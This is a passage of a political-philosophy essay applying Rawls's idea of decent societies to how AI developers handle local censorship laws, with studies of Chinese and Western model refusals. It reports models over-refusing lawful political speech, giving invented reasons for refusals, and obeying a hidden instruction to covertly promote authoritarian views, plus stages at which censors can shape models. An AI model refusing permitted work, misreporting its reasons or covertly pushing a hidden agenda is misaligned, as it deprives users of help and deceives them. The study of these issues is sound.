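That last limit is hard to reconcile with Rawls's hope that dissent will gradually change a people's idea of justice. Perhaps he meant that dissenters must argue from the society's own commitments, as the women of Kazanistan apparently did. Someone who wants to abolish the state religion would find it much harder to argue this way. Officials also decide where the framework ends, and could place any unwelcome objection outside it. The right to dissent would mean little unless they at least had to explain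 why they had excluded an objection.

### Why self-determination depends on dissent

Shang thinks this weakness affects the whole case for toleration. Liberals respect a decent people's institutions partly because the members have had a chance to challenge them, so that over time the institutions become the people's own choice. But Rawls's list leaves out the rights that protect such challenges, including free expression and peaceful assembly, so a government could honor every right on the list and still silence its critics.

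Shang describes governments that prosecute only a few dissenters, for endangering national security, breaking the rules on demonstrations or evading taxes. The trials frighten everyone else into silence, which the government can then cite as evidence of consent. Shang calls these governments "delinquent states" and places them between decent peoples and outlaw states. In Shang's view, a government that has to hide its conduct and intimidate its critics cannot justify that conduct even by its own society's standards, and outsiders who criticize it are defending the people's self-determination against their rulers.

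Shang would require every decent people to protect political expression, assembly, association and the right to form independent parties. This would remove the loophole, but independent parties are hard to combine with a system in which members take part through state-recognized groups. Shang may also underestimate what Rawls already requires. A government that punishes people for objecting fails the consultation requirement and so is not decent, regardless of which rights are on the list of human rights.

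Rawls protects a group's right to present objections at an official consultation, but he says almost nothing about the conversations that lead up to it. Before herders' delegates can object to a ministry's plan, for example, the herders have to find out what the plan is, talk it over and agree on an objection. A language model is most likely to be involved in these earlier conversations.

### A test for censorship laws

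The missing protection can be derived from what consultation needs in order to work. People can't object to a policy they don't know about, officials can't answer an objection nobody dares to make, and objectors can't explain why an answer is unsatisfactory unless they can check it. A censorship law is compatible with consultation only if members can still do three things:

1. **Learn** what a policy is and what effects it has.
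2. **Object** to it, alone or with others, without being punished.
3. **Receive an answer** on the merits from officials who have to justify the policy.

A censorship law is a policy, so members must also be able to learn that it exists, object to it and hear it defended. A secret list of forbidden subjects does not meet the first of these conditions.

Some liberal arguments about chatbots support the first condition. *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence* (Brown 2026) discusses the theorist Marciel's claim that citizens have two interests in political information. They need it to advance their own views competently, and they need their fellow citizens to have it so that those citizens don't support harmful policies. Marciel was writing about democracies, but the second interest may be even stronger in a consultation hierarchy, where members depend on delegates to speak for them and are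 badly served if those delegates are ignorant.

We also don't have to decide whether a chatbot has a right to speak, because a law that censors its output restricts its users. Brown describes a 1972 case in which the American government had refused a visa to Ernest Mandel, a Belgian Marxist whom a university had invited to a colloquium. The Supreme Court acknowledged that the refusal limited the rights of people who wanted to hear him. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein draws on the case to argue that a government must justify restricting speech that people want to hear, even if its source has no rights of its own.

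The test is much weaker than the liberal right to free expression. It allows a government to ban pornography, license newspapers and keep foreign films out of cinemas, as long as people can still discuss what the government does. Whether a law passes the test depends on the country's institutions as well as the law's wording. The same law could pass in the mountain kingdom, where the ministry answers objections, and fail in a republic whose councils exist only to pledge loyalty.

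### Four censorship laws

| Law | Result | Narrower version that could pass |
|---|---|---|
| No one may insult religion | Passes if courts read it narrowly | A ban on abuse of sacred figures or rites that leaves people free to criticize religious policy |
| No one may criticize the ruler | Fails, because members can't object | A ban on personal abuse of a monarch who makes no political decisions |
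| No one may report abuses by officials | Fails, because members can't learn what a policy does | A rule that protects victims' names |
| AI models must present the government's line as fact | Fails, because members can't tell what is open to dispute | A duty to include the government's view and label it as such |

The mountain kingdom's law against mocking the monasteries is an example of the first kind. Suppose the monasteries pay no land tax. The farmers can find this out, object and demand an answer without writing a song that mocks an abbot for greed. A model could decline to write the song and still supply the figures on land and tax. Something is lost, because people often use jokes to say what they don't dare to state plainly, but the consultation can go on without mockery.

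In a footnote, Shang distinguishes religious and moral censorship from political censorship. Censorship of religious insults may reflect a society's general opinion, whereas Shang considers political censorship unnecessary and often ill-intended. The distinction is useful but hard to apply where religious bodies hold political power. Only Buddhists can become ministers in the kingdom, so "the monasteries have too much influence" is a political objection. If the courts treat it as mockery, the law fails the test. General opinion also does little to protect a Hindu who says that Buddhist teaching is mistaken, so he would have to rely on Rawls's ban on persecution.

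A ban on criticizing the ruler more clearly fails Rawls's standard of decency. Under his guidelines, rulers make the final decision after consultation, so members can hardly object to the decision without criticizing the people who made it. The UN Human Rights Committee also considers laws that penalize criticism of the authorities incompatible with the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights.

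A ban on reporting abuses makes it impossible to know whether a society is decent. Suppose police in one valley beat herders who graze their animals on monastery land. If nobody may report this, the herders' delegates, who come from other valleys, don't hear of it or raise it, and the ministry sincerely believes there is no abuse. Consultation is supposed to stop such violations of human rights, but it can't if the people consulted don't know about them. A developer that trained its model to deny or avoid the subject would help hide the evidence it needs to judge whether the country is decent.

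Ordering a model to present the government's line as fact does more harm in one respect than ordering it to stay silent, even if no information is removed. A user who gets a confident false answer has no reason to look elsewhere, as they might if they got no answer. Rawls expects officials to present their decisions as decisions and defend them with reasons that others can dispute. If a model states that "the grazing rules have ended the conflict" as flatly as it states the boiling point of water, the user doesn't learn that this is the ministry's view and that the herders reject it. Adding "according to the ministry" would be enough to make the claim open to dispute again.

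A censorship law that passes the test is compatible with consultation, so a developer need not treat it as a sign that the country is not decent. The developer still needs a separate reason to help enforce it, because the UN Guiding Principles hold companies to the full right of free expression.

### Orders from China and the United States

China gives AI developers the most detailed instructions on political speech. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026) describes August 2023 rules that require AI-generated content to follow "socialist core values" and prohibit content that harms the nation's image. The regulator reportedly expects each developer to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test whether its model's answers are safe, along with 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that the model must decline. About half of the prompts to be declined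 concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party.

Companies must register an AI service before offering it to the public. By November 2025, they had registered 611 services and 306 apps, according to CEIAS, a research institute that studies Asia.

These orders fail the test at each step. True reports of abuse can harm a nation's image, so the rules restrict what people can learn. The prompts that models must decline include objections to the governing party. Anyone can read the published rules, but the companies' lists appear to be internal documents, so a user can't ask an official to defend a particular entry.

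Democratic governments also try to influence what models say. In July 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission asked for public comments on a proposed policy statement, which Calvert (2026) discusses in *Chilling Political Dissent*. The commission is concerned that companies may secretly train models to give ideologically distorted answers to factual questions. Calvert considers this premise speculative.

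A rule against secret distortion could help people learn about public affairs. But if officials decide which answers are distorted, companies may find it safest to repeat whatever the officials believe, and the rule would in effect order them to present the government's position as fact. The procedure is better than the Chinese one because the commission published its proposal and invited objections before adopting it. American developers may also be able to challenge such a rule in court. As Brown explains, the Supreme Court held in 2024 that social media companies make expressive choices when they moderate content, and a similar argument could cover a company's choices about its chatbot.

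Some American laws are easier to defend. California and Hawaii ban the sharing of deceptive AI content about candidates in the months around an election, as Calvet-Bademunt (2026) notes in *How Governments Worldwide Are Shaping What AI Can Say About Politics*. A ban on faked recordings leaves voters free to criticize a candidate in their own words. It would restrict that freedom only if officials could call harsh but honest criticism deceptive.

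### What Chinese models refuse

Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 political questions to models from China and elsewhere. The Chinese models refused far more often, and their answers were shorter and more often inaccurate. CEIAS reports refusal rates of 30% to 60% for the Chinese models and 0% to 3% for the Western ones. The gap narrowed on less sensitive questions, which suggests that weaker technology or a different market can't fully explain the gap.

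A high refusal rate could still come from general caution. To separate caution from censorship, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, compared refusals of harmful political requests with refusals of equally harmful non-political ones in four Chinese and four American models. The gap between the two groups of models was 18.4 percentage points larger for political requests. But with only eight models, about a quarter of the ways to divide them into two groups of four would give a difference at least as large (p = 0.243), so this comparison doesn't settle whether caution or censorship explains the refusals.

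Their other experiment gives stronger evidence because it compares each model with itself. The researchers wrote 216 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and varied three features:

- The activity took place in China, in a foreign democracy or in an invented place. Only the names of the cities and the government changed, for example from Beijing and Shanghai to Washington and Atlanta or to Kingsport and Fairhaven.
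- The user wanted either to express an opinion or to organize other people, for example by writing a statement about a policy or by running a petition campaign.
- The activity either supported or opposed the government.

The Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse when the activity took place in China. Their refusals depended more on whether a request involved organizing people than on whether it opposed the government, and they often refused to help organize even peaceful campaigns in support of the government.

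This matches earlier research on Chinese social media, where censors left much harsh criticism online but removed posts that could bring people together. Governments can use criticism to discover corrupt officials and local grievances, while protest threatens their hold on power. The criticism left online doesn't show that China allows the dissent a consultation hierarchy requires, because that dissent is something groups do. If people can complain individually but can't agree on a common objection, the government is gathering information from them without consulting them. The test therefore has to protect people's ability to object together.

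The models also refused some criticism that involved no organizing, although they could distinguish criticism from organizing when the researchers asked them to classify requests. Liu and colleagues plausibly suggest that this happens because a developer risks punishment for allowing too much and loses little by blocking too much. That incentive matters even when a law passes the test. The kingdom's courts might read the ban on mocking monasteries narrowly, but a nervous developer could still train its model to avoid the monasteries altogether.

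Other results show that developers can avoid this kind of filtering. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) measures whether models will help with propaganda campaigns. As a check, it included 50 factually grounded claims critical of China, such as that the military violently suppressed the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989. For ten of 19 models, willingness to help fell by less than ten percentage points on these claims. Claude Opus 5 helped with 83% of them, compared with 70% of harmless claims. *InfoOps Bench* attributes part of two Chinese developers' low scores to censorship.

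### Refusals outside the censoring country

Western models can also reproduce a foreign government's restrictions. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), Meta's Oversight Board asked ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI for flyers and poems criticizing the governments and leaders of ten countries. The models refused 34% of requests about the five countries that enforce laws against criticizing the authorities, and 14% of requests about the five that have no such laws or don't enforce them.

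The researchers sent their requests from Australia to computers mainly in the United States, so the restrictive countries' laws did not obviously apply. Gemini 3 Pro nevertheless declined to make a protest flyer about the king of Thailand and mentioned the country's law against insulting the monarchy.

Rawls's argument does not support refusals like this one. A decent people may seek influence abroad only in ways that respect other societies' civil liberties, and toleration protects its right to govern its own members. Even if a ban on criticizing the king were acceptable in Thailand, an Australian would have no duty to obey it.

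When models did give an opinion, they were more likely to say people should not protest against restrictive governments, often because of the danger. The danger is real for a user in Bangkok, and the model should explain it, but it can still write a protest flyer and not tell the user to stay at home.

The Board used only a small number of prompts and could not determine why the refusals differed. Training data is one possible cause. Fortune (2026) reports that a study in *Nature* found more than three million Chinese-language documents of interest in CulturaX, an open collection of text for training models. Several Claude and GPT models could reproduce distinctive phrases from Chinese state-coordinated media at rates between 3% and nearly 10%. A government can thus affect a foreign model by filling the Internet with its own account and deleting others, without sending the developer an order.

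### An audit of authoritarian answers

Refusals are easier to count than answers that favor obedience. *AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2026) tested 17 models from China, Europe, Russia and the United States for three authoritarian attitudes: support for harming people when an authority approves, submission to authority, and strong attachment to traditional norms. All the tests were in English.

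The benchmark has three kinds of task. Models responded to statements from 15 questionnaires that social scientists developed for people, first by choosing from fixed options and then in their own words. They chose what to do in 120 invented situations. They also completed 1,000 realistic writing tasks, such as drafting a policy statement on Saudi Arabia's politics.

Other models judged the answers written in the models' own words, and these judges missed many authoritarian ones. For the questionnaires, they recognized 38% of the answers that human annotators considered authoritarian and wrongly flagged 3% of the rest. The researchers corrected for this with a standard formula:

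true rate = (flagged rate − 0.03) ÷ (0.38 − 0.03)

If the judges flagged 10% of a model's answers, the estimated true rate would be 0.07 ÷ 0.35, or 20%. Such a large correction makes the estimates uncertain.

When models answered the questionnaires in their own words, the estimated share of authoritarian answers ranged from 15% for YandexGPT 5 to 79% for GigaChat. Both models are Russian, and across the benchmark a model's country of origin did not predict its results. On the realistic tasks, the rates were only about 1% to 8%.

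A decent people could fairly object to the part of this measure that covers attachment to tradition. Such attachment is compatible with everything Rawls requires, and a model that speaks well of an old custom doesn't weaken consultation. Submission does, because a people whose members think that rulers need not answer to them can't have real consultation. Submission was also the attitude that appeared most often in the realistic tasks.

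The researchers then gave each model a hidden instruction to secretly promote authoritarian views. The instruction worked on 15 of the 17 models. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused, and YandexGPT 5 answered much as before. So a government that wants a chatbot to present its position as fact may need only a paragraph of text that users don't see and the agreement of the company running the chatbot.

### Alignment methods as tools for censors

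Ball and Hackemann argue that this vulnerability is general. Researchers developed alignment methods to stop models from, for example, explaining how to build a bomb, but the same methods can stop a model from discussing a massacre. Whoever chooses the values decides which of these the model will do. A censor can intervene at three stages:

| Stage | What a censor can do | How lasting it is |
|---|---|---|
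| Before training | Remove documents, so that the model never learns of an event | Very lasting, but it requires control of the whole training process |
| Further training | Reward refusals and approved opinions | Lasting, though others can partly undo it |
| During use | Add hidden instructions, or block answers with a filter | Easy to change or remove |

*Financial Times* journalists watched the Chinese model Yi-large write an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal. A user who sees this at least knows that something was removed. Censorship is hardest to disclose when it is most thorough, because a model with no information about an event can't flag the omission.

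Ball and Hackemann consider the objection that governments can censor AI in other ways, such as banning a foreign model outright. That is true, but people notice a ban, and a group could raise it in a consultation. They may never notice an omission that a developer has trained into a model they use every day. Ball and Hackemann also warn that companies may apply the strictest country's rules to everyone because separate versions cost more. The Oversight Board's results are consistent with this, though they don't show that it happened.

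Ball and Hackemann want alignment research to continue, with more disclosure by developers, tests that outsiders can run without a developer's help, and competition among many models. They count any use that violates the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as misuse. Because the Declaration includes a right to free expression, a filter against mocking the monasteries would probably count as misuse, even though the law behind it could pass the narrower test for a decent society. Their standard suits decisions about what a developer should build, while the narrower test suits judgments about whether a society with such a law can still be decent.

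### Whether a notice gives a reason

The notices OpenAI promises for legally required omissions resemble the reasons Rawls requires officials to give, but they serve only some of the same purposes.

Suppose a farmer in the kingdom asks for the history of the monasteries' tax exemption. The answer ends with a note that OpenAI has left out some criticism of the monasteries because the law against mockery requires it. The farmer now knows that the law affects his question, and he can ask his delegate about it. Without the note, neither he nor anyone else would have learned of the omission. As Liu and colleagues point out, people can find and count deleted posts, but only the user who receives a refusal sees it.

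The note explains why OpenAI removed the text, but not why the kingdom has the law or why the law should cover a question about taxes. Only officials can explain that, and the note doesn't oblige them to. The filter may make it easier for them to stay silent. If the police arrested a poet for mockery, a judge would have to defend the conviction in open court, where Rawls expects officials to show their sincerity. When a filter blocks the poem, there is no arrest or trial, and the developer's lawyers have decided what the law means.

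The notice must also be accurate. The Oversight Board found that models often gave reasons for refusing that appeared to be invented. Some refused to write flyers criticizing leaders such as Xi Jinping, citing a general policy against criticizing named world leaders, then wrote the same kind of flyer about Donald Trump or King Charles. A model's explanation of its own behavior is not reliable evidence of the cause, so a developer would have to write and check its notices separately instead of leaving them to the model.

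The Board recommends that notices identify the country and the restriction, and that companies publish how they respond to government requests. A developer could go further by telling users which official or consultation body hears objections to the law, forwarding their complaints anonymously, and publishing the replies. The notice would then help people obtain a reason for the restriction, although the government would still have to give one.

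A government might forbid an AI from providing certain text and from telling users that it has withheld it. Members of the society could then not learn that the restriction had affected their question, so the law would fail the test whatever it was meant to protect. OpenAI's published policy does not cover that case. The company would have to break the law, break its promise to users or withdraw the product.

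## Where a decency threshold for AI behavior would lie

A developer would do better to decide which local norms it will accept for local users, and which it will refuse, before it has to choose between breaking a law, breaking a promise and leaving a market. The decency threshold is the line between the norms it accepts and those it refuses. A developer could apply this threshold to whole societies, to particular norms, or to the things a model does.

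| What the threshold sorts | What the developer examines | What it accepts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Societies | A country's conduct abroad, human rights record and consultation | Every local norm if the country is decent, and otherwise none | Decent countries are rare and hard to identify |
| Norms | Whether a decent society could have the norm | The norm, in any country | The same norm can do more harm under a worse government |
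| Acts | What the model would do, and to whom | Some kinds of adaptation, in any country | A harmless-looking act can be dangerous in some countries |

### Judging the society

Sorting whole societies by decency stays closest to Rawls. In the mountain kingdom, a developer would accept the holy-day closing, the law against mockery and whatever the courts say about divorce. In Muscat it would accept nothing, and would need some other reason even to allow a festival greeting. Both results are too crude, because even Kazanistan had norms about women that its own judges could not defend, and a festival greeting does no harm anywhere.

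The developer also has to find out which countries are decent. Suppose that 3 out of 50 non-liberal states are decent, and that the developer's assessment of any one state is right 90% of the time. These figures are an illustration, not an estimate, though Förster's lenient search also ended with three countries. On average, the assessment would pass:

- 2.7 decent states (3 × 0.9)
- 4.7 other states (47 × 0.1)

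About 64% of the passes (4.7 of 7.4) would be wrong, because the other states are so numerous that even a small error rate among them produces more passes than the decent states do. The developer would need to judge about 94% of states correctly for half of its passes to be right, and 99.3% for nine in ten to be right.

A second assessment would help if its mistakes were independent of those in the first. If a state had to pass both, 2.43 decent states and 0.47 others would pass, and only 16% of passes would be wrong, though the developer would also turn away about one decent state in five. But two assessors will tend to make the same mistakes if they read the same human rights reports and the same governments keep them out of their prisons. Errors will also be uneven, since an openly brutal state will seldom pass, but a republic whose councils only pledge loyalty may pass often.

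Regimes also change. If each decent state had a 5% chance per year of ceasing to be decent, about 23% of the states that rightly passed would no longer qualify after five years. The developer would have to repeat its assessment regularly, but it would have a strong incentive to overlook a change, because it might have to tell a government on which its license depends that the country is no longer decent.

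### Judging the norm

A developer can avoid grading governments by considering whether a decent society could have a given norm. The answer stays the same even if a coup replaces the government. For example, a decent society could close its markets on a holy day, so a model may leave that day free in a trader's schedule in any country that has the custom. The developer refuses to help imprison people for changing their religion in any country, because no decent society could do that.

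Rawls's short list of human rights allows a decent society many norms, including unequal inheritance, divorce by a husband's declaration and licensed newspapers. If a developer accepts any norm that a decent society could have, it would also accept these laws from a dictator who copied them but left out the consultation that earns a decent society toleration.

Norms that would each pass by themselves can also combine to restrict people more severely. A woman who inherits half a share can still support herself if she is free to take a job. If she also needs her husband's consent to work, to travel and to open a bank account, she may be close to the forced occupation that Rawls prohibits. To notice this, the developer has to assess the society around the norm, which it was trying to avoid.

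### Judging the act

The remaining option is to accept some of the five kinds of adaptation and refuse others. A model could state any law and use polite local manners in every country, but the developer would need much stronger reasons before letting it withhold content or help enforce a rule. This fits the developer's responsibility, which is for its own product and not for a country's constitution. It also lets a user in a badly governed country have a model adapted to her dialect and holidays.

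The same act can have very different effects in different countries. Suppose a clerk asks a model to sort 4,000 households by religion. In the mountain kingdom, the ministry may want the list to lower market fees for Hindu traders. Elsewhere, the police may want it to identify households to target. The developer can't tell these cases apart without knowing something about the country and the office that made the request.

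The kinds of adaptation also overlap. *Cultural Adaptation in Large Language Models for Political Discourse* (Zaghouani, 2026) distinguishes three levels of adaptation. In translation, a model keeps the meaning and changes the language. In discourse, it follows local ways of arguing and addressing people. In ontology, it represents a society's own political concepts, which affects what it presents as a "proper political order". Models are least reliable at the level of ontology. The Arabic word *shura*, for example, involves a religious and communal authority that "deliberation" lacks. A model takes a side while seeming only to describe if it explains *shura* to a student as an unfinished parliament or as the natural way to govern Muslims.

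English political words have the same problem in the other direction. Zaghouani cites fieldwork among Wolof speakers in Senegal, for whom *demokaraasi* has more to do with solidarity and collective security than with choosing between candidates. If one of them asks whether a village decision was democratic, an answer about ballots may not address what they meant. A careful model would explain both senses of the word. It would do the same with *shura* and also say who disputes the official meaning.

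Despite these difficulties, the act is the best place to start, because a developer usually knows what its model will do much better than it knows how a foreign government works. The developer can then examine the norm and the society only when an act could seriously hurt someone, so most cases don't require those less certain judgments.

### Rawls's list and OpenAI's red lines

Some acts should be forbidden for AI in every country. Rawls's short list of human rights and OpenAI's red-line principles could each set this threshold, and each includes items the other lacks. The table uses the wording of OpenAI's 2025 *Model Spec*.

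| Subject | Rawls's short list | OpenAI's red lines |
|---|---|---|
| Killing and torture | Life and security, including the security of ethnic groups from genocide | No help with violence, including genocide, torture and war crimes, or with terrorism and weapons of mass destruction |
| Subsistence | A right to it | None |
| Forced labor | Freedom from slavery, serfdom and forced occupation | No help with human trafficking or forced labor |
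| Religion and thought | Enough liberty of conscience, though not equal liberty | No help with persecution |
| Personal property | A right to it | None |
| Formal equality | Similar treatment of similar cases | No "targeted or scaled exclusion", but no general rule of consistency |
| Children | No separate right | No help with child abuse |
| Privacy | None | No mass surveillance, and privacy in conversations with AI |
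| Manipulation | None | No manipulation or undermining of human autonomy |
| Public life | None, though a decent people must consult its members | No "eroding participation in civic processes" |

The gaps in OpenAI's principles concern material needs. Suppose a ministry asks a model to plan grain deliveries that skip a district whose delegates opposed the government. The plan plainly violates a right to subsistence, but OpenAI could refuse under its red lines only by arguing that it amounts to persecution or exclusion. If the ministry wanted help seizing herders' cattle without payment, no red line would clearly apply, although another of OpenAI's policies might.

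The gaps in Rawls's account mostly concern things that computers make easy. In 1999, a government that wanted to read everyone's letters needed a very large staff, but a model can now do much of the reading. Rawls's longer list of rights would narrow this gap because it includes privacy.

On exclusion, OpenAI's principles seem stricter than Rawls's full test of decency. Kazanistan, Rawls's only example of a decent people, reserves its high judicial offices for Muslims. If its civil service asked a model to remove Christians from a list of candidates for the highest court, the task would be targeted exclusion in the literal sense, and OpenAI would refuse to help. As with press restrictions, liberal governments can tolerate a rule that a company declines to administer.

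OpenAI's principle about civic participation is weaker than Rawls's consultation requirement in one respect, because it covers only the erosion of participation. If people have never had any say in politics, their government could use a model to keep them out without eroding anything.

A developer could sensibly refuse whatever either list rules out. This minimum would still permit a good deal of injustice, so it can't be the whole threshold.

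### Users in societies that are not decent

Developers will probably deploy AI in benevolent absolutisms and burdened societies more often than among decent peoples. The people of a benevolent absolutism had no real part in making its rules, so a developer can't present those rules as the people's choice.

Suppose the council of experts that governs the island closes a rural clinic after one of its surveys, and a resident asks a model how to get it reopened. In the mountain kingdom, the model could refer her to a delegate, and the ministry would have to reply. On the island nobody has to answer her, so the model's help matters more. It can find the figures on travel times, draft a letter and suggest how to reach other patients. This would fit OpenAI's current rules, which Newsroom America describes as defining support for human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose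 and act for themselves.

The model shouldn't turn her question about a clinic into a lesson on elections. Mowshowitz quotes a passage from the new *Model Spec* warning that a model undermines human agency if it "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". A model would do this if it assumed either that she longed to vote or that she was content with the council.

The developer can follow the island's building code and food rules because residents benefit from them whoever wrote them, but it should be accurate about their source. It can post a notice that "the council requires this", but it shouldn't describe the rules as "in keeping with local values" when nobody has asked residents whether they agree.

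Burdened societies lack the political traditions, skills or resources to become liberal or decent. In Rawls's view, other peoples owe them assistance only until they can manage their own affairs, even if they are still poor by then. He thought money alone rarely achieves this, because a society's political culture matters most. He saw no easy way to change that culture, but advice may help, particularly about women's interests.

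Rawls relied on the economist Amartya Sen. In the Indian state of Kerala, women gained education, property and a role in politics. Births per woman fell from 3.0 in 1979 to 1.8 in 1991, lower than in China, without the coercion China used. Sen also studied four famines and found that a fall in food production need not be the main cause; the governments had failed to distribute the food there was.

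A developer deciding what to adapt to in a burdened society should consider that a practice may survive because the institutions that should replace it don't work. Suppose a widow's land customarily goes to her husband's brother, although the law gives it to her, and the nearest court is two days away. A model should tell her what the law says, where she might get legal aid, and whether the village elders have ever decided for a widow, rather than follow the local norm and help her hand over the land. Similarly, if officials ask a developer to filter out reports of hunger because the reports embarrass them, complying would remove some of the pressure on them to send food.

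The duty of assistance falls on peoples, but its aim is also a useful guide for a company. An overstretched land office might let a model draft all its decisions and never train its own clerks. The office would work faster, but the country would be no closer to managing its own affairs. A developer can reduce this risk by having the model explain each draft to the clerks and by letting the office keep its records in a form other software can read.

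### Access to another model in place of emigration

Rawls requires a right to emigrate, but a user who can't exercise it may still be able to switch away from the local version of a model. OpenAI relies on something like this when it points users of restricted versions to its consumer products. A civil servant whose ministry has removed a subject from the office chatbot could ask ChatGPT about it at home.

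Changing models is far easier than emigrating, because users don't have to sell a house, learn a language or find a country willing to admit them. With a different model, the unbelieving schoolteacher in the mountain kingdom could read the arguments for atheism this evening and still teach his class tomorrow.

But he would still live under the same laws, and the monastery's delegates would still speak for him. Emigration gives a person another government, whereas access to another model only gives him other answers. If the police can see which services he uses, it may also put him in danger. Like Rawls's right to emigrate, access has to be more than formal. It is real only if:

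- the law allows people to use the other model;
- they can afford it, and it works well in their language;
- they can use it without the authorities finding out;
- they know that the local version leaves something out.

The condition about language is harder to meet than it looks. If a developer trains only the restricted version in the kingdom's dialect, the people with the least schooling will have the least access to an alternative.

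Competition won't necessarily fix this. OpenAI gives outside developers wide latitude because it trusts that those who restrict users too much will do badly "in an open market". But the market isn't open when a ministry buys one chatbot for every school, or when a government licenses some models and blocks others. Access to other models can even make the local version worse if the people most likely to complain about it are the first to stop using it.

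Rawls doesn't treat emigration as a substitute for the rights of those who stay. A state that persecutes Hindus is not decent even if it pays for them to leave. By the same reasoning, access to an unrestricted model elsewhere can make a limited omission easier to accept, but it can't excuse a developer for helping the police or hiding information people need to stay safe.

### The tests in one table

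The table applies the threshold to three kinds of society. The common floor of Rawls's rights and OpenAI's red lines applies in every cell.

| What the model does | Decent society | Benevolent absolutism | Outlaw state |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the local rule | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a warning about how officials apply it |
| Adopts local manners | Yes, unless they rank people | The same | The same |
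| Assumes the norm by default | Yes, if users can notice the assumption and correct it safely | For practical matters such as holidays, but not for what users believe | The same, and the model never takes silence for agreement |
| Withholds content | Only if people can still learn about policies, object and get an answer, and the developer has a separate reason to help; always with a notice | Only non-political content, with a separate reason and a notice | Only what the developer would withhold anywhere |
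| Argues for the norm or helps enforce it | Argues only when a user asks; enforces only rules with an independent justification, such as food safety | The same | The same, if officials can't turn the tool to other uses |

A state that violates the human rights of a minority as a matter of policy belongs in the outlaw column, even if it is orderly, prosperous and threatens nobody abroad. Rawls counts such states as outlaws, though he thinks only severe cases call for intervention. Burdened societies have no column because they differ so much from one another. A developer deploying AI in one would have to look at which of its institutions work and use the column that fits best.

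A country's status hardly affects the first two rows, so a developer that misjudges the country will still treat most requests correctly. The mistake matters mainly when the model withholds content. Combining the tests greatly reduces the harm from the 64% of passes that would be wrong in the example, though it doesn't make the developer better at recognizing decent societies. A developer that isn't sure should use a stricter column, since a user usually loses nothing by getting an uncensored answer about land tax.

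Decency still matters because a decent government can tell the developer what the people concerned think. If the kingdom's ministry asks for a filter, its officials can explain what the monks and poets said in the consultation, and the developer has good reason to listen carefully before it replies. A dictator's letter comes with no such account.

### Whether the threshold should be higher

A liberal may answer that this is still too accommodating, since a developer that offers the same egalitarian model everywhere puts very little pressure on anyone. Rawls also allowed outsiders to make aid to burdened societies conditional on measures that protect women's human rights, including a requirement that women make up a majority of any group that represents women's interests. He denied that this improperly undermines a society's religion or culture. If donors can attach that condition to aid,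 the liberal may say, a developer can insist on equal citizenship in its own product. This argument draws support from Gabriel's more general point that AI which merely avoids unsafe outcomes may still be far from what is best.

The table already sets a higher standard than decency for withholding and enforcement, so the liberal has most of what they want there. Raising the threshold for the first two rows would mainly hurt users, who need to know what an unjust law requires. The comparison with aid is also weaker than it seems, because Rawls's condition protects basic human rights, not equal citizenship, and he forbids governments to offer decent peoples incentives to become liberal.

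The liberal has a better case on defaults. Suppose a Hindu mother in the kingdom asks for a list of careers that might suit her clever daughter. A model that followed the local norm would leave out "government minister", because only Buddhists may hold the post. The model could just as easily list the post and explain the law. The mother loses nothing by reading one more line, and without it her daughter may never learn that there is a law to object to. So a default may follow local practice about dates and forms, but it shouldn't quietly lower a person's aspirations.

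### Whether a foreign company may set one

A critic in the kingdom may reject the whole exercise and ask who authorized a company in San Francisco to decide which of the kingdom's laws are acceptable. OpenAI is somewhat uneasy about this too. It doesn't want models to choose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society, because OpenAI would then be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Setting a decency threshold seems to require that kind of adjudication.

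OpenAI's procedure for revising its *Model Spec* doesn't remove the worry. The company says that any employee can propose changes, people from many departments approve them, and public feedback has led to many revisions. But no group of users has a right to a reply, so by Rawls's guidelines the procedure is closer to the island's surveys than to the kingdom's consultation. Zaghouani's examples strengthen the objection, because a company that learned the meaning of "consultation" mostly from English texts may fail to recognize it in another form.

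It doesn't follow from the critic's argument that a developer should build whatever a government orders. A printer needs nobody's authorization to turn down a job, and a company remains responsible for what it makes. If the complaint is that people had no say in the rules, removing the threshold wouldn't fix it, because the country's rulers would then decide, and in most of the countries at issue their subjects can't hold them to account either.

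The objection does limit what the developer may claim. The developer can decide what its own model will do, but it has no authority to decide what the kingdom may do with other tools or to declare the kingdom's institutions illegitimate. The objection is strongest against defaults, because users absorb them without having chosen them and a developer can't avoid having some. The developer should therefore share decisions about defaults. Zaghouani recommends review boards that include members of the communities concerned, clear rules on consent, and ways to obtain redress, primarily for the data that models learn from. A developer could use similar boards to review its defaults.

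Such boards would work well in the kingdom, where the monasteries, the herders and the Hindu traders could each send someone. If a government picks the members or arrests them afterwards, the boards would work badly, and the developer may have to rely on anonymous reports and on emigrants, whose views may differ from those of people who stayed.
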